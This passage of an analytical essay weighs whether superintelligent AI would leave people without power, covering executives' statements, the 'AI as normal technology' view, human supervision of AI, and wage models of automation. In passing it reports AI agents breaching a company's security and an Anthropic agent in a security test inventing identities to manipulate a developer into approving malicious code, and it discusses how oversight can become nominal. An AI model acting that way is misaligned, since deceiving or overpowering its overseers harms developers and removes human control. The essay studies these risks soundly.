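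Zuckerberg and Altman disagree about what should come first. Altman would solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Zuckerberg thinks that if billions of people use and scrutinise AI agents, the companies must have solved alignment, because people won't trust agents that act against their interests. Social media feeds are a good counterexample. Altman calls them misaligned AI in his essay because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones, yet enormous numbers of people use them.

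Suleyman relies less on a balance between agents than on keeping each system specialised and subordinate to people. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft says it will accept less capability in return for human control. Suleyman concedes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. Specialised systems make that problem easier, but people may still defer to them. If a medical system is right far more often than the doctors, a hospital has good reason to follow it whenever they disagree, and the doctor's signature becomes a formality. The same could happen in one field after another, although people could still switch each system off.

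### Leaving decisions to a better judge

Keeping decisions in human hands may not be worth defending. People want power largely because it helps them get other things, such as good health and a safe neighbourhood. If an AI system understands what they care about, knows more than they do and reasons better, it should get them more of those things than they would get by deciding for themselves. People already let pilots fly them and surgeons operate on them. Someone who accepts this reasoning can agree that people would stop making most decisions but deny that they would be worse off.

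The same reasoning applies to public decisions. Amodei suggests that AI could help courts apply vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment" more impartially, help citizens find common ground, and make sure they receive the benefits they are legally entitled to. He does not propose replacing judges, but if the goal is impartial rulings, it is hard to say why a less impartial human should make the final decision.

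*Who's in Charge?* also distinguishes deference from disempowerment, defining deference as disempowering when it distorts people's beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their own values.

One objection is that people do not always know what they value before they choose. They may find out by taking the wrong job or supporting the wrong cause. *Who's in Charge?* treats values as something each person must discover, so even a well-meaning system could do harm by telling people what they value. Amodei describes an extreme case in which an AI system watches people's every move and tells them what to do and say. Their lives might be "good" but would lack freedom and any pride of accomplishment. A defender could reply that a well-aligned system would leave people plenty of choices because they value choosing.

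That reply leaves the system free to take the choices back. A tenant with a long lease and a tenant with no lease but a kind landlord may live equally well for years, but only the first can insist on staying. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes the second tenant's position as domination, because her landlord could interfere in her life at will even if he never does.

Zuckerberg writes that extra tax revenue from Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, paid for $50,000 bonuses for local teachers. Platformer, citing *The New York Times*, notes that officials held no public meeting before announcing the project, which involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements. The teachers may well be pleased with the money, but residents had no chance to bargain over the deal.

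The difference matters even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose a woman gets 60 of the 100 things she wants by deciding for herself, and would get 90 by relying on an AI system if it works as promised. If it fails and she cannot take back control, she gets nothing. Relying on it is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in three. If she can take back control, a failure returns her to 60, so she has little to lose by trying. This assumes that she would notice the failure and still be able to decide for herself.

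People may also refuse to hand over some decisions, however good the machines are. *What will remain for people to do* describes "moral limits" to automation, which apply to tasks where people believe a human must exercise moral judgement, as they might for sentencing a murderer. These limits last only as long as people hold that belief, and such beliefs can change. Amodei notes that many people already find it easier to discuss their personal problems with AI than with a therapist.

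### Barnett's two arguments

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize goes further than Zuckerberg or Altman. He thinks people could do well even among stronger AI systems with their own aims, because law and property could protect them. Fighting wastes resources, and everyone who owns something benefits from secure property. A frail pensioner, for example, keeps her house although most of her neighbours are strong enough to throw her out. If AI systems could also own property and sign contracts, they would have their own reasons to support the courts that protect people.

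But the pensioner's neighbours expect to grow old themselves, and many have elderly parents. AI systems would have neither reason to care about her. They could respect one another's property but not people's, much as European settlers in North America enforced their own land titles while taking Native land. Barnett could answer that taking one group's property through the legal system makes every other group nervous. That would protect people only if AI systems thought the same could happen to them, rather than seeing people as an obvious exception. Legislators could also harm people without breaking any law, for instance by taxing land so heavily that only the most productive owners could keep it.

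Barnett also argues that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad. As his comparison with the aristocracy illustrates, a group can lose its dominance without anyone wronging it. Something similar happens when one generation leaves the world to another with different values. People might not mind AI systems controlling most of the economy if they kept comfortable homes, good health and their friends.

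Aristocrats lost their privileges but kept the vote and the same legal rights as everyone else. Danes have little influence over world affairs but govern their own country. Both groups lacked dominance but could still refuse changes on matters important to them. Barnett's argument is strong if people keep that ability, because a small share of a huge economy could be plenty. It is much weaker if they lose it, which can happen even in a peaceful transition.

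### Wang's warning about a handover

In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its superintelligence laboratory, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he believes in a future where everyone has more agency, but thinks it probably requires the whole industry to depart from "the 'default path' in front of us".

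Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unlimited recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves, or over systems a thousand times smarter than people. Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang also criticised "lazy thinking" in the industry, meaning the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. His objection also applies to leaving society's decisions to a well-aligned system, because people would still be handing over control.

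Wang's sense of urgency came partly from mathematics. Days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still checking the proof, though The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cited a report that independent experts thought it almost certainly valid. Wang reasoned that AI systems will be able to automate AI research because it is less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. That does not quite follow, because even a proof that is extremely hard to find can be checked line by line, while AI research also requires choosing and running experiments. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps.

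Wang was much less clear about what should change. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the statement but pointed out that Wang neither said Meta would slow down nor asked the government to intervene. Fithian found "no hint of what alternative he has in mind", Common Dreams reported. The Free Press Journal noted that Wang did not say whether Meta's own approach was part of the default path.

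*Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a follow-up post in which Wang said the path was not inevitable. He pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and to Zuckerberg's call for companies to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people. The delay shows that a company can hold back a product, but reserving most computing power to serve people conflicts with the arithmetic of self-improvement that Zuckerberg described.

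Meta's earlier statement, *Personal Superintelligence*, predicted that the rest of the decade would decide whether superintelligence became a tool for empowerment or "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". Wang goes further, warning that the industry is currently heading the wrong way. This is one executive's judgement, and he has an interest in presenting his employer as responsible. But it is difficult to argue that wider access will automatically empower people when a leader of the company that makes this promise most loudly does not expect it to.

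### How people use AI now

Evidence about current users comes largely from AI companies. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, analysed 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude. The data belong to Anthropic, and two of the four authors worked there when the study appeared, so they had a commercial interest in the product. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment* and were already worried about the effects AI might have.

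The study calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade them that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

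The study mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterwards. The most common severe risk, that of seriously distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the study treats as a condition that can make disempowerment more likely. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

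Low rates can still affect many people. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 carried a severe risk, that would be 400,000 severe-risk conversations a week. This is only an illustration, since users of other chatbots may behave differently.

Some people relied very heavily on Claude. They asked what to say to a romantic partner, received complete messages with emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying, and came back for the next message. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some users also sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

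In conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model. The kind of people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters. Dependence that builds up over months is also hard to see in single conversations. And because these rates cover only possible harm, they don't measure whether users on the whole gain more control over their lives than they lose.

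Software engineers and AI researchers hand over much larger pieces of work. Amodei says that some of the strongest engineers he has met now leave almost all their coding to AI, and OpenAI's research staff use several days of agent effort for each day of their own. Both accounts come from companies describing work with their own products. But the amount of work people hand over is a poor measure of how much control they give up. An engineer who delegates a whole program can still decide what it is for and reject the result, while someone who asks Claude how to answer a partner's text message has delegated a tiny task but perhaps the whole decision.

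Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than usual. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher. These results count against Zuckerberg's idea that people will reject agents that do not serve their interests. A company that trains its agents on users' immediate approval could make them both more popular and more disempowering. The researchers leave open another explanation, that many people simply want to defer.

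## The view that outperforming people does not bring control

Zuckerberg, Davidson and Kulveit disagree about who would gain power from machines that outperform people, but all three expect a large shift in power. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor do not. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed how almost everyone works but stayed under human control. They call AI "normal" but still expect changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, with people and organisations in charge throughout.

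### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is how well a system does a task, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they draw this distinction and use it to reject the idea that superintelligence would make human labour superfluous. A system that designs electricity grids better than any engineer is very capable, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it and gives it permission to act.

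*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, identifies the main disagreement as whether more capable systems inevitably become more powerful. If they do, safety depends on keeping control of the systems themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think instead that people decide how much power to give AI systems, so safety depends mostly on institutions, incentives and rules. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank can refuse transfers above a certain amount, no matter how clever the program requesting them is. This works only if the program can't break into the bank, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did get past another company's security.

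Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that capability will go as far as the companies expect. Narayanan lists three limits on human performance in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a World Bank talk. In chess, people are limited by how many moves they can calculate. In writing, the limit lies in the task itself, so there may be little room to improve on the best writers. In medical research, people are limited by a lack of knowledge, and a faster thinker would still have to wait for trial results. Narayanan thinks most tasks are not like chess.

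"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If these predictions fail, that could prove the paper's view wrong. The paper counts tools, including AI, as part of human ability. That is reasonable, since accountants normally work with spreadsheets, but it makes the view harder to refute, because improvements in AI also make the people it is compared with more capable.

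### From invention to adaptation

A new method has to pass through four stages before it changes society, and each has its own speed limits. Narayanan illustrates them with software:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much users gain | Making a capable model reliable |
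| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use the product well and safely |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changing organisations, laws and customs |

The second stage is harder than it looks because small errors accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a 100-step job without an error only about 37 per cent of the time.

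The fourth stage is the slowest. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes how factory owners first replaced steam with electricity but kept the gears and belts that carried power through the building, and this did not work well. It took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, in which power went wherever workers needed it and owners rebuilt the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired people. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades too, and thinks it has not really begun even in software, where programmers adopted AI early.

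As firms adapt, Narayanan expects most human work to become specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them. He compares this shift to the Industrial Revolution, which redefined work almost completely. Control can include checking a system's decisions, restricting what it can access, auditing its records or installing an automatic cut-off. He and Kapoor think people can control AI without first aligning it or making a scientific breakthrough. Dung, who expects a misaligned system to outwit its supervisors, would disagree.

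### Which premises they deny

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny the second and fifth of the five premises behind the inference from the companies' goal to disempowerment. They agree that firms will adopt AI, but they expect AI with human supervisors to offer the most competitive combination of quality, speed and cost. They also think slow adoption will give people many chances to correct course.

They doubt the first premise in its strongest form, because they think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. But their argument doesn't rely on this doubt, and they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They think the third premise, that institutions serve people partly because they need people, could be true without leading to disempowerment, because employers and governments would still need people to direct the machines. They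 also don't assume that votes and ownership will be enough. Narayanan wants governments to protect a free press and fair labour markets, and worries about "unchecked capitalism".

"People and organisations" could keep control even if most people lost it. If a firm with 1,000 employees needed only 20 supervisors, humans would still run it, but the other 980 would have no leverage over it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that AI will disempower everyone than against the claim that it will disempower most people, unless supervision needs a very large workforce. They do expect inequality to be among AI's harms, as it has been for other technologies.

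### What machines could do by late 2026

When the essay appeared, many readers wrongly took it as a prediction that AI progress would soon stall. That prediction would now be hard to defend. In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

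ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score among the leading models was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that by September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software around the model and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's working memory. The difference supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model and a product, but it also suggests that good engineering can sometimes close the gap between the two quickly.

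Results on persuasion matter more for power, because a system that can change people's minds may get them to lift the limits on it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction look much less certain, since asking strangers for money is close to the skill they had in mind. It does not refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests.

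Tests of paid work are closer to their concerns than puzzles are. OpenAI introduced one such test, GDPval, in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief. Experts in each occupation compare the AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the system wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, about 48 per cent, and in December OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for its GPT-5.2.

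The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what Astra could do, but the contrast between the two tests is more useful. In late 2025 a system could match professionals on nearly half of well-specified tasks and still fail almost every complete project. A GDPval task has a clear brief and requires one piece of work, whereas a freelance project can involve many files and formats, and one bad part may make the whole project unsaleable.

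A newer paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap in research. It gave agents questions from two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when judging work on their own questions. Still, the agents failed after the coding was done, at the stage where Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain useful. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, includes an August 2026 article based on the paper. Its title states that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research", and the "yet" suggests that this may change.

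### What firms have done with them

Firms have adopted AI much more slowly than its benchmark scores have improved. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. But new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, and the survey's yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a florist who drafts emails with a chatbot from a bank that has automated its call centres.

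Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The agents may achieve little, or they may work but rivals use them too, so customers get the savings through lower prices. We can't tell which from profits alone, and in the second case AI would be changing the economy a good deal.

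Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A team that saw both increases would write more than twice as much code per release as before. The extra code may improve existing products, or much of it may be of little use. Either way, writing code was evidently not the only limit on what these programmers could produce.

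Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this. They argue that earlier technologies have already sped up the easiest parts of most jobs, so the parts AI handles are often not the bottleneck. In law, faster drafting may lead each side to produce more documents without leaving anyone better off. They also warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent used them on any given day. Narayanan's slides make a similar point with older figures, which show that around 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

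*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) goes further and calls people's adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sympathetic to people who feel overwhelmed. Internet users in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea before they could afford a computer, but a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide straight away whether to use it.

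### A delay or a lasting limit

Slow adoption preserves human influence in the long run only if it stops short of full replacement. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objects that a technology on the scale of electricity seems rather abnormal even if the change takes decades. Electricity took 40 years to transform factories, but it did eventually replace steam power. That history supports the claim that replacement will be slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor need their separate argument that people will keep control to show that it will be limited.

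A simple formula shows why the two can look alike for years. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding is 40 per cent of the work on a program and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job gets only about 1.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would not take it past 1.7, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it. If AI learns to do those things too, and the share of the work that it speeds up tenfold rises to 90 per cent, the whole job becomes more than five times faster. Today's slow growth in output is consistent with both a permanent bottleneck and one that the next few models will remove.

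Whether *p* keeps rising would distinguish them. Narayanan and Kapoor think some of the remaining work will stay with people because of law, liability and the need for people to specify what they want. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) cannot think of a task that AI could never learn, even managing other AI systems, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing the task and train a model on the recordings. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander also disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that control without alignment is enough.

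New companies could provide some of the missing evidence. An established firm has to work around its existing habits, contracts and managers, whereas a firm founded in 2026 can organise itself around AI from the start. If new firms with very few employees take customers from established ones across many industries, slow adoption was mostly a delay. If they hire people for the same roles, the limit probably lies in the work itself. Researchers could also repeat Demirer and colleagues' study every year to see whether releases and downloads catch up with coding.

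How often people have to intervene would be more direct evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. That suggests human direction still mattered at OpenAI. However, a single figure cannot show a trend. If the rate fell, it might be because the agents needed less help, or because people had stopped checking closely. To tell which, researchers would need to let some tasks run without intervention and compare the results.

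Some limits on AI last only as long as people want them to. A law requiring a doctor to sign prescriptions restricts AI, however good the software becomes, until legislators repeal it. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. If so, the pace of change would depend as much on politics as on the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if it is wrong, probably all of it is. The August 2026 Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Altman and Musk saying the world is already in the "singularity", the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development. Axios adds that even a very rapid advance in the labs could take far longer to change daily life.

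### When supervision becomes nominal

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into jobs supervising AI. Critics reply that a supervisor who is slower and less able than the system may control it only in name. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* describes a future in which people are merely thoughtless "approvers".

Speed is the simpler problem. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, she can check 120 of them. She has to let the other 880 through unchecked, slow the system down by a factor of about eight, or use a second AI system to choose which decisions she sees. Most employers will prefer the third option, and her control will then depend on whether the second system shows her the decisions that need checking.

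A gap in ability is worse, because it gives an employer a reason to discourage real supervision. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Its supervisor does well to catch half of them, but she also wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 990 good decisions, or about 20. Her supervision therefore raises the number of bad outcomes from 10 to 25. Her employer will notice and tell her to object less often. She will still have the authority to overrule the system, but she will be in trouble if she uses it. The calculation changes if the five mistakes she catches would have been disasters, so people may keep real control over nuclear weapons for longer than over insurance claims.

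Supervisors may also lose the skills they need, as happens in the model in *The enrichment paradox*. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that nobody might then be able to repair the system when it fails. Systems might even manipulate their supervisors directly. Axios reports that an Anthropic agent in a permissive security test invented identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code.

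Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that good control has never required reviewing every decision. A factory owner who can't repair a machine can still install a fuse, hire an inspector and keep the machine away from children. Likewise, a company can deny an AI agent access to the company's bank account without understanding the agent's reasoning. Checking work can also be easier than doing it, as when a client who couldn't design a bridge has independent engineers test it. These methods are good at preventing particular harms, but much less good at keeping people in charge of overall direction. A board can stop its AI system from spending more than $1 million and still not know whether the strategy the system recommends is right. If the system's strategies usually work, the board will usually approve them. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective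 Altruism Forum, doubts that a world where chief executives defer to AI on many decisions should be called normal.

Mitchell proposes "strategic friction", building in points where the work stops until a person has engaged with it. A hospital might ask a doctor to write down her own diagnosis before she sees the system's, so that she keeps practising and her agreement is an independent check. But this takes some of the doctor's time with every patient, and a rival hospital that skips the step can treat more people.

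## Whether people could still earn a living

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working because somebody has to direct the machines. Economists have an older reason to expect paid work to survive, and it applies even if machines need no direction and do every task better than people. A machine that is busy with one task cannot do another, so it can make sense to hire people for the tasks where they save the most machine time. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries gain from trade.

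### Why a worse worker can still be worth hiring

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make 50 care visits in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or make 2 visits. The machine is far better at both, but each visit it makes means 2 fewer reports, while each visit the person makes means only half a report fewer, so she should do the visits. Her 2 visits save 0.04 hours of machine time, enough for 4 more reports. If people want more visits than human carers can provide, employers will compete for her until she earns the equivalent of 4 reports an hour, compared with 1 if she wrote reports herself.

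No employer will pay a worker more for an hour of her work than for the machine time that could replace it. If 0.04 machine-hours could replace it and a machine-hour rents for $500, she can earn at most $20 an hour. If machines become more plentiful and the rent falls to $50, she can earn at most $2 an hour. But a report that takes 0.01 machine-hours then costs 50 cents instead of $5, so her maximum hourly wage still buys 4 reports.

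Land, food and energy might not get cheaper in the same way. Suppose she needs $1,500 a month for rent, groceries and electricity, and these prices stay the same. She has to work 75 hours a month at $20 an hour, but 750 hours at $2, which is more than the 744 hours in a 31-day month. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this danger as a worsening of people's terms of trade, meaning they get less in exchange for their work. Energy and food might become cheaper if machines build the power stations and run the farms. Land is less likely to become cheaper, because nobody can make much more of it and the owners of the machines may want it too.

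A worker's share of total income shrinks as machines work more hours, even if her wage doesn't fall. If she earns the equivalent of 4 reports an hour and a machine earns 100, labour gets 3.8 per cent of the total when there is one machine-hour for every hour that people work, and 0.4 per cent when there are ten.

Better machines do not necessarily lower her pay, measured in reports. If they become twice as good at both tasks, she still earns 4 reports, because replacing her takes half as much machine time but that time is worth twice as many reports. If they become twice as good at visits only, her pay falls to 2. So her pay depends on whether she can do something that is relatively hard for machines.

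The example also leaves out the machine time needed to supervise her. Each hour she works saves 2 minutes and 24 seconds of machine time. If a machine has to spend that long instructing her and checking the results, she saves nothing, as in Duvenaud's example of the twelve-year-olds. A wage of $2 an hour would also be illegal in the United States, where the federal minimum is $7.25, so she might have no job. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but the work may not pay enough to live on.

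### Why wages might rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to wages while machines are still taking over work. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and only people can do the rest, but that level keeps rising. The tasks complement one another, so doing a lot of one does little to make up for doing too little of another.

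With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where K is the amount of machinery, L the amount of labour, Φ the fraction of tasks that machines can do, and A general productivity. The wage is Y²(1 − Φ)²/(A·L²). Both formulas hold as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Past that point, so little human-only work remains that some people have to do tasks machines can also do. People and machines then become interchangeable, output is simply A(K + L), and an hour of work earns A, the same as a unit of machinery.

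Setting A and L to 1 and K to 10 gives these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Early automation raises wages because machines do some of the work in abundance and people concentrate on the tasks that remain scarce. Later, wages fall because too many people crowd into too few tasks. When Korinek and Suh make the tasks in their model more strongly complementary, wages rise until machines can do about four fifths of them, then drop abruptly by about 85 per cent.

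The table holds the amount of machinery fixed, but people would build more of it, which makes labour scarcer again and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In the version where some tasks always remain too hard for machines, with their numbers, wages grow fastest if machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 per cent, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse.

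They simulate four scenarios, two of which use the range of 5 to 20 years that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
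| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, some never | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the economy ends up growing by 18 per cent a year, while wages settle at a little over a third of their starting level. People who owned enough capital could still live very well, but those who had only their labour would be much poorer than before.

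Two extensions have opposite effects on wages. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. If machines also automate research, A grows, and because the wage never falls below A, wages can then recover and pass their old level. Korinek and Suh consider both effects plausible but do not combine them in one model, so the long-run level of wages remains an open question.

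If the most skilled workers can do harder tasks than everyone else, a shrinking group of them may earn more and more while most people's pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Average pay would then be a poor guide to how most people were doing.

### Wages that stop growing with the economy

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Korinek and Suh reach that point only in some scenarios. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

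In the simplest version of his model, output ends up as

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is all the computing power in the economy, H is the amount it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is now the output that one unit of computing yields. A worker earns A multiplied by the computing needed to replace her. The carer earns her wage in the same way, since replacing her takes 0.04 machine-hours and each machine-hour yields 100 reports.

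Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power of all human brains and Q is that of all machines, so it approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ and might one day reach 10⁵⁴. At the lower estimate for the brain, eight billion people still have about 80,000 times as much computing power as their machines. If the machines' total doubled every year, it would overtake the human total in about 16 years, and ten years after that labour would receive about 0.1 per cent of income. This assumes that a machine needs as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, but it could need much less or much more.

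Restrepo explains why Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee people any essential jobs of their own. If only people produced food, for instance, food output would stay roughly fixed while the output of everything else multiplied, and it would soon be worth using machines for food as well. He calls this bottleneck work, because the economy cannot keep growing unless such work expands too. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them.

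The economy can keep growing without an increase in other work, such as crafts, hospitality or live performance. Some of this supplementary work may remain entirely human, but its pay can't keep rising, because firms would automate it if it paid more than the cost of the computing that could replace it.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce there what they used to produce, so an efficient market would have them work outside it only if their work was worth at least as much there. Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no computing at all, while the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is relative to today's wage, which existing machines have already raised. In their model, too, full automation leaves the wage no lower than it would be with no automation.

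The separate-zone argument also concerns workers as a group, and it works only if labour and computing are the only scarce things. People in a real zone would need land and would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo answers that combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land. That helps landowners, but tenants would still have to pay the higher rent.

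Wages during the transition also depend on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of a whole occupation. A worker who had trained for ten years would then earn no more for her skill than the cost of the computing that replaces it.

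Restrepo's title refers to the economy no longer depending on human workers, a loss that wages don't measure. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy nobody would notice much difference. People could therefore have jobs and decent pay but be unable to achieve anything through a general strike, so employment alone would not show whether they still had influence.

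### Work that machines might never take

The strongest objection to both models is that machines may remain unable to do some essential tasks. Such tasks become more valuable as the work around them gets cheaper. If machines did everything in a hospital except one step that needed a nurse, the hospital could treat more patients only by hiring more nurses, and their pay would rise. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario works this way, and its wages grow indefinitely.

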